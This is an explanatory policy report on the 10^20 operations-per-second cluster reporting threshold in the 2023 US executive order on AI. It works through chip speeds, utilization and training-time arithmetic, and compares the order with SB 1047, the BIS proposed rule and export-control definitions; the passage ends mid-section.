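# The 10^20 Operations-per-Second Reporting Threshold for AI Computing Clusters in US Policy

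## What the 2023 order required and the units it used

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that required the Commerce Department to find out who owned the country's largest AI computers and where they were. Until Commerce wrote its own test, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaflops, for a cluster of machines in a single data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

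An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of enormous numbers of these steps, so people usually measure the size of a training run in operations and the speed of a computer in operations per second.

### Clusters, and why governments watch them

An AI cluster is built from chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), was the leading chip of this kind when the order came out, and Google makes its own, called TPUs. The chips are installed in racks of servers, and a fast network connects them so that thousands can work on one model at the same time. The network's speed matters because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training and do no arithmetic while they wait for data.

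*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an example from Meta. Each server held eight H100 GPUs and two ordinary processors. Nvidia's NVLink connected the eight GPUs inside a server, and a separate network connected the servers. Meta used up to 16,000 of these GPUs together to train the largest Llama 3 model.

This equipment needs a building with a lot of power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so operators pipe liquid over the chips and expel the heat through large outdoor equipment that satellites can photograph.

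That physical bulk is a large part of the case for monitoring clusters. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while hardware stays in one place, takes up space and comes in units an inspector can count. They estimate that a system of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They also find that the computing used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. A very large cluster is therefore a reasonable sign that its owner or a tenant could train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

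A computing cluster is also an early sign of an advanced model, because it has to exist before the training run can begin. Sastry and colleagues write that before the order, the US government typically learned of an advanced model only when its developer announced it. Their paper appeared a few months after the order, so it documents thinking in the field but cannot prove what the drafters had in mind. The government later gave a similar reason. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that ran the reporting scheme, said it needed to know how many US companies were developing the most powerful models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so.

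The sign is rough, though. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data center does not reveal which models are inside. Most AI computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, so an owner could pass the threshold without ever training a frontier model.

### A quantity and a speed

The order used two large powers of ten that are easy to confuse. The first, 10^26 operations, is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and the second, 10^20 operations per second (op/s), is a computing speed.

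In an example from Epoch AI, the AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion op/s, and training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 operations. The iPad would need about 1.3 × 10^13 seconds, or roughly 400,000 years, to do that training, if it had enough memory. A faster machine would perform the same number of operations in less time.

The usual abbreviations are easy to confuse. "FLOPs" normally means a number of floating-point operations, while "FLOPS" on a chip's data sheet means operations per second. The petaflop/s-day has a speed in its name but measures a quantity, the work a machine running at 10^15 op/s does in one day, which is about 10^20 operations. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 op/s would do the same work in about a second.

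### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, general models that could pose serious risks to security. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished models, how those models were protected, and the results of safety tests.

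The duty to report clusters fell on the hardware's owners, including companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". It applied to cloud companies that rented out their chips and never trained a model, as well as to AI developers. The Biden administration asked these owners to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which was much less than it asked of model developers. The list does not include who rents the machines or what runs on them.

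Section 4.2(b) then set the test for which clusters counted. A cluster had to meet every part of it:

- It had "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- The machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". A gigabit is a billion bits. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of links joins them, even when no cable runs directly from one to the other.
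- The cluster had "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per ...", followed by the words "for training AI". Integer operations work on whole numbers. Floating-point operations work on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation, which suits very large and very small values.

The 10^20 figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The same paragraph required the Secretary, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" those conditions. BIS said in its September 2024 Federal Register notice that it would update them as appropriate. Section 4.2 contains no derivation of the number, so readers have to infer from other evidence what size of machine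 it described.

Section 4.2(b) set a threshold for models as well as for clusters. The model threshold covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10^26, though one appeared to have passed the biological threshold.

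Both reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure US industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of the country's industrial capabilities. BIS explained in the Federal Register that an earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. Section 705 generally keeps companies' answers confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

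In section 4.2(c), which also used the cluster figure, the Biden administration told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under the interim test, a model qualified if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 description. This part of the order relied on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

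### Measuring the speed of a cluster

To check whether a cluster reaches 10^20 op/s, its owner has to multiply the number of chips by the speed of one chip, but each chip has several speeds.

They differ first in number format, also called precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each value. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the choice of format to writing a sum of money as "$15,228,349,053.84" or as "$15 billion". The short version is less exact, but it takes less memory and is quicker to work with. AI developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade and have been moving toward 8-bit since. Developers rarely publish which format a run used, and a single run can mix formats. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 describes a feature that chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in each layer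 of the network during training.

The other difference is between dense and sparse performance. Dense performance is the peak speed when the chip computes every value. If some of the values are zero, in a pattern the hardware recognizes, the chip can skip them, and the manufacturer may then advertise twice the speed. For the H100, Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public reference on computing hardware, lists the two side by side:

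| H100 number format | Dense peak | Sparse peak |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion op/s | 1,979 trillion op/s |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion op/s | 3,958 trillion op/s |

The figure 1,979 appears twice with different meanings, which is a common source of error. NVIDIA's product page shows only the higher, sparse figures, marked with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* documentation explains that the asterisk means the values are half as large without sparsity.

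A cluster's rated speed also depends on how operations are counted. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In its Federal Register notice, BIS counted this step as two operations and called that the industry convention. The speeds in the table use the same convention.

A cluster's theoretical maximum is the peak speed of one chip times the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues define the performance of an AI supercomputer this way, using advertised speeds without sparsity. Epoch AI does the same calculation for the cluster that probably trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the order. With 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at about 3 × 10^14 op/s each, the total is 7.5 × 10^18 op/s, about one-thirteenth of the cluster threshold.

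The theoretical maximum appeals to regulators because anyone can calculate it from a purchase record and a data sheet, but it is a weaker guide to how useful a machine is. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large training runs, despite a higher peak speed, because of its software. The measure is even less reliable for inference. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed but roughly matches it on some inference work because it has fast memory.

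No training run reaches the theoretical maximum. The share it reaches, often 30 to 40 percent, is called its utilization. To measure it, engineers estimate the operations that the model mathematically requires, commonly six per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. They divide this total by the time taken, then divide the resulting rate by the dense peak. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports 43 percent on 8,192 H100s and 38 percent in a later stage of training on 16,384. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware, attributes some of the loss in Meta's runs to slow chips that hold up the others, uneven division of work, pauses to save progress and chips that slow down to avoid overheating.

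Other runs fall well outside the usual range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards in openly available models, reports 558 trillion op/s per H100, or 56 percent of peak, on a small system of 128 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18 percent when the average includes slow periods after restarts. The B300's dense 16-bit peak is 2,250 trillion op/s, so even at 21 percent each chip did more useful work per second than the H100s in Meta's run.

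To compare clusters made of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025. The order's threshold comes to about 101,000 H100-equivalents if each H100 is counted at its dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion op/s. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, Epoch's data center figures instead compare chips by 8-bit speed. The two methods give the same count for a cluster of H100s, but different counts for chips whose 8-bit speed is not exactly double their 16-bit speed.

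The order did not say which number format to use when counting operations. About 50,500 H100s reach 10^20 op/s in dense 8-bit operations, half as many as in 16-bit.

Whether 10^20 op/s was a sensible reporting threshold for clusters depends partly on whether a cluster of that speed suits a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting models. It also depends on which real facilities, if any, met the cluster threshold while the order was in force, and on whether 10^20 op/s continued to describe the same kind of machine as chips became faster.

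## Calculating how long a threshold cluster needs for a 10^26 training run

A cluster that just meets the 10^20 op/s threshold needs about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training that made a model reportable. But developers of the largest models usually train for about three months, and a cluster one-third as fast can do the same work in that time. An owner could therefore have a cluster capable of training a reportable model without having to report the cluster.

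### From speed to time

The length of a training run equals its training compute divided by the number of operations the cluster actually performs each second:

time = training compute / (theoretical maximum × utilization)

At its theoretical maximum, a threshold cluster would finish a 10^26-operation training run in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. Real runs are slower. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster completes 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 34 percent, it takes about 34 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21 percent utilization for steady running on B300 chips, and at that rate the run would take about 55 days.

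Utilization is the least certain number in the formula. Epoch AI has estimated it for only 22 models, and those estimates rise by about 10 percent a year. The largest Llama 3.1 model offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates from the model's parameter count and training data that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, and R&D World reports that training took about 31 million H100 GPU-hours. At their dense 16-bit peak, the GPUs could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, which implies an average utilization of about 34 percent. Meta measured a higher 38 to 43 percent during training, possibly because its measurements exclude interruptions that the GPU-hour total includes.

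The training compute is also slightly uncertain, because regulators have to decide whether to count only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, or also the later stages, in which developers adjust it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pretraining. They write that fine-tuning, one of the later stages, usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Even 14 percent would add only four days to a 29-day run. Developers have since put much more computing into the later stages, so the choice matters more now.

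An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. A developer can do the run on 101,000 chips in 29 days or on 32,500 chips in 90 days. Either way, renting the chips costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price.

All of these figures rate the H100 at its dense 16-bit speed. Because the order named no number format, an owner might have used a higher rating and reached 10^20 op/s with fewer chips. A developer who then trained in 16-bit arithmetic would need longer:

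| Speed used to rate each H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 op/s | Days to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 101,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit dense, or 16-bit sparse | 50,500 | 58 |
| 8-bit sparse | 25,300 | 116 |

The usual claim that a threshold cluster needs one month therefore assumes the case in the first row. The cluster in the second row would also finish in 29 days if the developer trained in 8-bit and got 40 percent of the dense 8-bit peak. The rest of this calculation uses the dense 16-bit rating unless otherwise stated.

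### How small a cluster can reach 10^26

Turning the formula around gives the speed that a cluster needs in order to finish a run in a chosen time:

speed = training compute / (time × utilization)

For 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization, the results are:

| Length of run | Speed needed | H100s | Share of the cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 10^20 op/s | 101,000 | 100 percent |
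| 60 days | 4.8 × 10^19 op/s | 48,800 | 48 percent |
| 90 days | 3.2 × 10^19 op/s | 32,500 | 32 percent |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10^19 op/s | 16,300 | 16 percent |

The last row is close to a system that existed while the order was in force. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, which have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 op/s. At the 38 percent utilization Meta reported for that number of chips, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 188 days. Epoch AI lists the run at 89 days, and at the same average pace Meta would have reached 10^26 after about 234 days. Meta could thus have trained a reportable model in six to eight months on a cluster at one-sixth of the threshold.

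### How long developers train

Whether those smaller clusters matter depends on how long developers are willing to wait. In 2023 and 2024 they routinely waited three months. Epoch AI's table of training lengths contains six models that took at least 10^25 operations, and all six trained for between 89 and 104 days:

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
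| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

The table also includes shorter runs, but they were much smaller. ByteDance and Peking University trained a model for 21 days using 3.9 × 10^24 operations, about one twenty-fifth of the model threshold. Amazon trained its Titan model for 48 days using 4.8 × 10^24. The data include no one-month run close to 10^26 operations.

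Training lengths have also grown. GPT-3 took about 15 days in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022. Epoch AI analyzed 38 models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they came out, and found that training time has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The six models in the table above show no such rise between early 2023 and early 2025, so much of the increase may have come before the order. If the longer trend continues, the smallest cluster a developer would use for 10^26 operations will shrink each year, even if chips don't improve.

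There is probably a limit to how long developers will extend a training run. A developer aiming for a particular release date can get more operations by starting earlier, but must then commit to older chips and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. At those rates, starting a year later makes each month of training about four times as productive.

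Let r be the combined rate of progress, ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 per year. If a run lasts T years and ends on a fixed date, its value is proportional to T × e^(−rT). A longer run gains value from the first factor but loses value from the second because it starts with older technology. The value is greatest when T = 1/r, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months for the longest sensible run.

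Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its model assumes smooth progress. The model leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run. On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

A cluster running for 8.6 months at 40 percent utilization would need only 1.1 × 10^19 op/s, one-ninth of the threshold, to perform 10^26 operations. About 11,200 H100s would be enough. That capacity is a reasonable lower bound for the clusters a regulator would have to watch to see every plausible 10^26 run in a single data center.

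Estimates for larger runs also assume several months of training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. If those were H100s running at 40 percent utilization, the run would last about 146 days.

### The first runs above 10^26

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above the model threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it on February 17, 2025, about four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. If the run lasted 90 days, xAI must have started it while the order was still in force.

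The table of training lengths estimates Grok 3's training run at 3.5 × 10^26 operations, while a separate Epoch AI list of large models gives 4.6 × 10^26 and labels the estimate high-precision. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s, with ten times the computing it had used for Grok 2. That many chips would supply 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days, close to the 200 million that R&D World reports.

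The lower estimate fits this hardware better. It implies utilization of about 45 percent at dense 16-bit speed, just above what Meta measured. The higher estimate would require 60 percent, remarkably high for 100,000 chips, unless xAI used more chips, trained for longer or did some of the work in 8-bit. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^25, so a tenfold increase also supports the lower estimate. Under both estimates, Grok 3's training compute was well above 10^26.

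Those 100,000 H100s had a combined dense 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^19 op/s, almost exactly the cluster threshold. At a steady pace, xAI would have reached 10^26 operations on about the 26th day of training, roughly as the formula predicts. It then kept training for another two months, choosing a normal training length and a larger model over a quick run of 10^26 operations.

GPT-4.5 may have passed 10^26 operations earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At 40 percent utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26, both above the model threshold.

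Epoch AI's list of large models gives a lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated this by comparing GPT-4.5's scores on standard tests with those of models whose training compute it knew. On models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too low by that factor, the true total is above 10^26. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, since Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the total number of operations.

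At the low end of the hardware range, 40,000 H100s have a dense 16-bit peak of about 4 × 10^19 op/s, so OpenAI could have trained a reportable model with 40 percent of the computing speed that made a cluster reportable. OpenAI also did the training in more than one place. Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough computing available.

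Evidence about other early models is weaker. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but calls the estimate speculative, and its reasoning allows for anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It gives no training time for the model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and 246 million H100-hours, which a threshold cluster of 101,000 H100s would supply in about 101 days. It warns that the Grok 4 estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

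In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### Whether the threshold was too high

Soon after the order came out, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the high threshold would not capture every cluster capable of training frontier AI. They still thought the threshold would be useful because it would identify the companies that matter most for governing frontier models.

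They also calculated, in a footnote, that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to train a 10^26 model. At the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion op/s, however, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 would need only about 38,000 H100s for 90 days, or 60,000 for 57 days. The footnote gives no chip speed, but its figure of 60,000 would be right if each H100 peaked at about 630 trillion op/s.

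The correction strengthens their criticism, because 60,000 H100s reach only 59 percent of the threshold and 38,000 reach only 38 percent.

How much the gap mattered depends on who owned the smaller clusters. A large cloud company with one cluster above the threshold and several below it would have come to the government's attention anyway, which supports Heim and colleagues' reply. A newer company whose only cluster had 35,000 H100s would not have had to report that cluster, but if it planned to train a 10^26 model itself, the separate duty on developers would have required it to report its plans.

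The cluster threshold was more of a problem in the part of the order on foreign customers, where a training run had to meet both thresholds to count. A foreign customer who rented 32,500 H100s in one data center for 90 days could have reached 10^26 operations on a cluster too slow to qualify. For these customers, the cluster threshold excluded the kind of three-month run that leading developers were doing.

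A lower threshold would have closed much of the gap. Commerce would have had to set it at about 3 × 10^19 op/s to cover 90-day runs, and at about 10^19 op/s to cover the longest sensible runs. But more owners would then have had to report. Heim and colleagues argue for confining oversight to the small number of companies and customers at the frontier, partly to limit the compliance burden.

Another argument for tracking speed as well as total operations is that a customer could avoid a limit on training compute by training part of a model with one cloud provider and then moving to another, so that no provider sees 10^26 operations. If each provider also records the speed available to the customer, it can recognize one working fast enough to reach the limit. This argument supports having a speed threshold, but not specifically 10^20, because a customer who spreads the work over six months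 needs only 1.6 × 10^19 op/s at any moment.

### Where the figure came from

No official or insider appears to have publicly explained why the drafters chose 10^20 op/s. The public argument was mostly about the 10^26 threshold for models. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that people who had helped write rules of this kind acknowledge the rules are an imperfect starting point for separating current AI systems from more powerful successors. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objects to the 10^26 figure, asking whether curing cancer might take a model of that size.

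The idea that the drafters had a one-month training run in mind is therefore an inference from the arithmetic, though a plausible one. The thresholds differ by a factor of exactly one million, and a run that needs a million seconds at full speed takes about a month at normal utilization. Someone who started from 10^26 operations and wanted a round number for the hardware could easily have arrived at 10^20.

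Other explanations fit about as well. The drafters may have rated chips by their sparse 8-bit speed, the largest number in Nvidia's advertising. About 25,000 H100s would then reach the threshold, roughly the number of older A100 chips that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. In 16-bit arithmetic, such a cluster would take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, which is much closer to the length of real runs.

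Alternatively, the drafters may have wanted a threshold well above the speed of 2023's machines. Heim and colleagues describe the model threshold as a level that minimizes regulation of existing systems while capturing the next generation. Training GPT-4 took about one-fifth as many operations as the model threshold, and its cluster had about one-thirteenth of the speed in the cluster threshold. If the drafters followed the same reasoning for hardware, they did not need to assume any particular training length.

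### What a cluster's speed reveals about its use

Even if the drafters did match the two thresholds deliberately, the owner of a 10^20 op/s cluster would not necessarily use it for a 10^26 run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the leading company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. They estimated the required speed by dividing each run's training compute by its length and adjusting for 40 percent utilization.

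If the same ratio held for a company whose best cluster just met the threshold, its largest run would need only 10^19 op/s. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, that would produce about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a third of the model threshold and a little less than Meta used for Llama 3.1. This suggests that the owner of a 10^20 op/s cluster was training GPT-4-class models, which the order did not require companies to report.

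The tenfold ratio is only a rough guide to any one company, because it compares the industry's fastest systems with its largest runs, which may belong to different owners. Pilz and colleagues also had to estimate some training lengths, and they rated each system by its fastest number format because their data on models did not record which format developers used. For a system of H100s, this is the 8-bit peak, so the ratio falls to about five if the run used 16-bit arithmetic. The ratio could also be too low, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and may be missing a system larger than the known leaders.

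By Pilz and colleagues' method, training Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days requires about 1.1 × 10^20 op/s. That is more than a quarter of the 8-bit peak of xAI's cluster, even after xAI expanded it to 200,000 chips.

Much of the remaining capacity goes to experiments, which Pilz and colleagues left out of their comparison. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that the final run for GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. That run, OpenAI's most expensive of the period, would then account for less than a tenth of its research and development computing.

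GPT-5 is an even clearer example of training compute not rising with hardware. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Someone who knew only how much hardware OpenAI had would have expected a larger final training run.

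Owners can also divide a large cluster among many jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. A cluster at the order's threshold could complete about five. Over a year at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for twelve runs of 10^26 or sixty of GPT-4's size. The threshold covered even a cluster that trained no models because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it concerned possession of the hardware and not its use.

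The formula therefore gives an upper limit on what an owner could have trained. Heim and colleagues explain that cloud providers can calculate such a limit for each customer from billing records, by multiplying the peak speed of the assigned chips by the time they were available and by an assumed utilization. To find out how much computing a customer actually used, a provider would need measurements from the machines, such as the chips' counts of executed instructions, the data moving through their memory, their power consumption and the traffic between servers. The order did not require cluster owners to report any of these measurements.

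## What the legal texts counted as a cluster

Between October 2023 and September 2024, federal officials and California legislators wrote three definitions of a large computing cluster. All three use 10^20 op/s, but they differ on which operations to count, how fast the network must be and whether the machines have to be in one place. Under the loosest reading of the executive order, about 25,000 H100s were enough to make a cluster reportable, while under a stricter reading 100,000 fell just short.

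### Three definitions with the same number

The oldest definition is in Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). California legislators copied most of it into Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated developers of the largest models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, already contains the copied definition. The wording is the same in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text both houses passed in late August. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the bill went to the governor on September 9, 2024, who vetoed it on September 29.

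BIS published its own version in the Federal Register on September 11, as a proposed rule.

| | Executive order | SB 1047 | BIS proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^20 op/s | At least 10^20 op/s | More than 10^20 op/s |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sparse speeds | Not addressed | Not addressed | Excluded |
| One multiply-and-add | Not addressed | Not addressed | Two operations |
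| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data center | No condition | No condition |
| Connection with AI | "for training AI" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" | "for AI training" |
| Main duty | Report the cluster | Identify certain customers | Notify BIS of the cluster |

Some of these differences are trivial. For example, the order's drafters left out "at least", so read literally, the definition covers only a cluster of exactly 10^20 op/s. This was clearly unintended, and both later versions correct it.

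A change of verb in the BIS draft could have mattered more. The order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, while the draft regulation applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that had owned its cluster for years might have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS probably didn't intend to exempt such companies, since its summary of the rule includes companies that possess clusters.

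The BIS notice is also unclear about whether the order's technical conditions would still apply. In its request for comments, BIS wrote that it had included those conditions and was also seeking views on updated ones, but the draft regulation contains only the updated ones.

### Which operations to count

In the week President Biden signed the order, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the White House had not told companies whether to measure speed in 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit operations. It guessed that the White House meant 16-bit, because AI companies usually report performance that way.

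The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and an integer operation in similar terms, but it gives no bit length for either. It also counts assignments, which store values, while data sheets give rates of arithmetic. An owner therefore could not apply the definition literally using a manufacturer's figures.

A real cluster shows how much depends on the choice. Meta has two flagship systems with 24,576 H100s each, according to Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*. The rating of one of them varies by a factor of about 60:

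| Speed used to rate each H100 | Speed of 24,576 H100s | Share of the cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit dense | 1.6 × 10^18 op/s | 2 percent |
| 16-bit dense | 2.4 × 10^19 op/s | 24 percent |
| 8-bit dense, or 16-bit sparse | 4.9 × 10^19 op/s | 49 percent |
| 8-bit sparse | 9.7 × 10^19 op/s | 97 percent |

The cluster falls short of the threshold on every reading. Counting sparse 8-bit operations, Meta would have needed only about 700 more H100s, or 87 more servers, to reach it. Counting 64-bit operations, at the matrix speed Lockwood lists for the chip, Meta would have needed about 1.5 million H100s in total.

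The order's wording gives some evidence about which number format to count. The capacity had to be "for training AI", and developers do not train large models in 64-bit arithmetic, so the 64-bit reading is implausible. The words "theoretical maximum" favor the fastest format that developers actually train in, which on an H100 is 8-bit. The order also allowed for integer operations, but this makes no difference for an H100, because NVIDIA lists the same speed for 8-bit integers as for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Data Center Dynamics's guess of 16-bit therefore fits industry practice in 2023 better than the text. A careful owner whose cluster reached the threshold at 8-bit but not at 16-bit would have had good reason to report it.

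The order also left unclear whether a multiply-and-add counted as one operation or two. Counting it as one halves every speed in the table, so an owner would need about 202,000 H100s to reach 10^20 op/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Few people would have read the order this way, since manufacturers count two.

BIS resolved two of these uncertainties in its draft by excluding sparse speeds and counting a multiply-and-add as two operations. But it did not choose a number format, so Meta's cluster would have been at either 24 or 49 percent of the threshold, rather than 97. The smallest reportable cluster would have had either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s. Under the order and SB 1047, the range was 25,300 to 101,000 if a multiply-and-add counts as two. Chips with 4-bit arithmetic would have widened the draft's range again.

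### How Commerce measured computers for export control

BIS had less excuse than most for leaving out the number format, because it had already dealt with the same problem twice in its export controls.

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of chips and equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) explained that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, machines that perform at least 10^18 op/s, and wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The rule, as quoted in KPMG's summary, defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop here is 10^15 op/s.

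Numerically, 100 petaflops is one-thousandth of the cluster threshold, but the difference in hardware is much smaller. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, roughly one-seventieth of the number needed to reach 10^20 op/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two figures without their formats overstates the hardware gap by a factor of about 15.

Fixing the format at 64 bits makes the supercomputer definition clear, but it suits scientific computing better than AI. An H100 does about 15 times as many dense 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. A chip with no 64-bit hardware could still be excellent for training AI, but a cluster of such chips could qualify only on its 32-bit speed.

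BIS took a different approach to individual chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). As Mondaq reported, BIS announced the changes on October 17, 2023, 13 days before Biden signed the order. They introduced a score called total processing performance and restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

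total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. The 2 counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts.

A short format raises the speed but lowers the bit length, so the two changes roughly cancel out. For an H100, the dense figures are:

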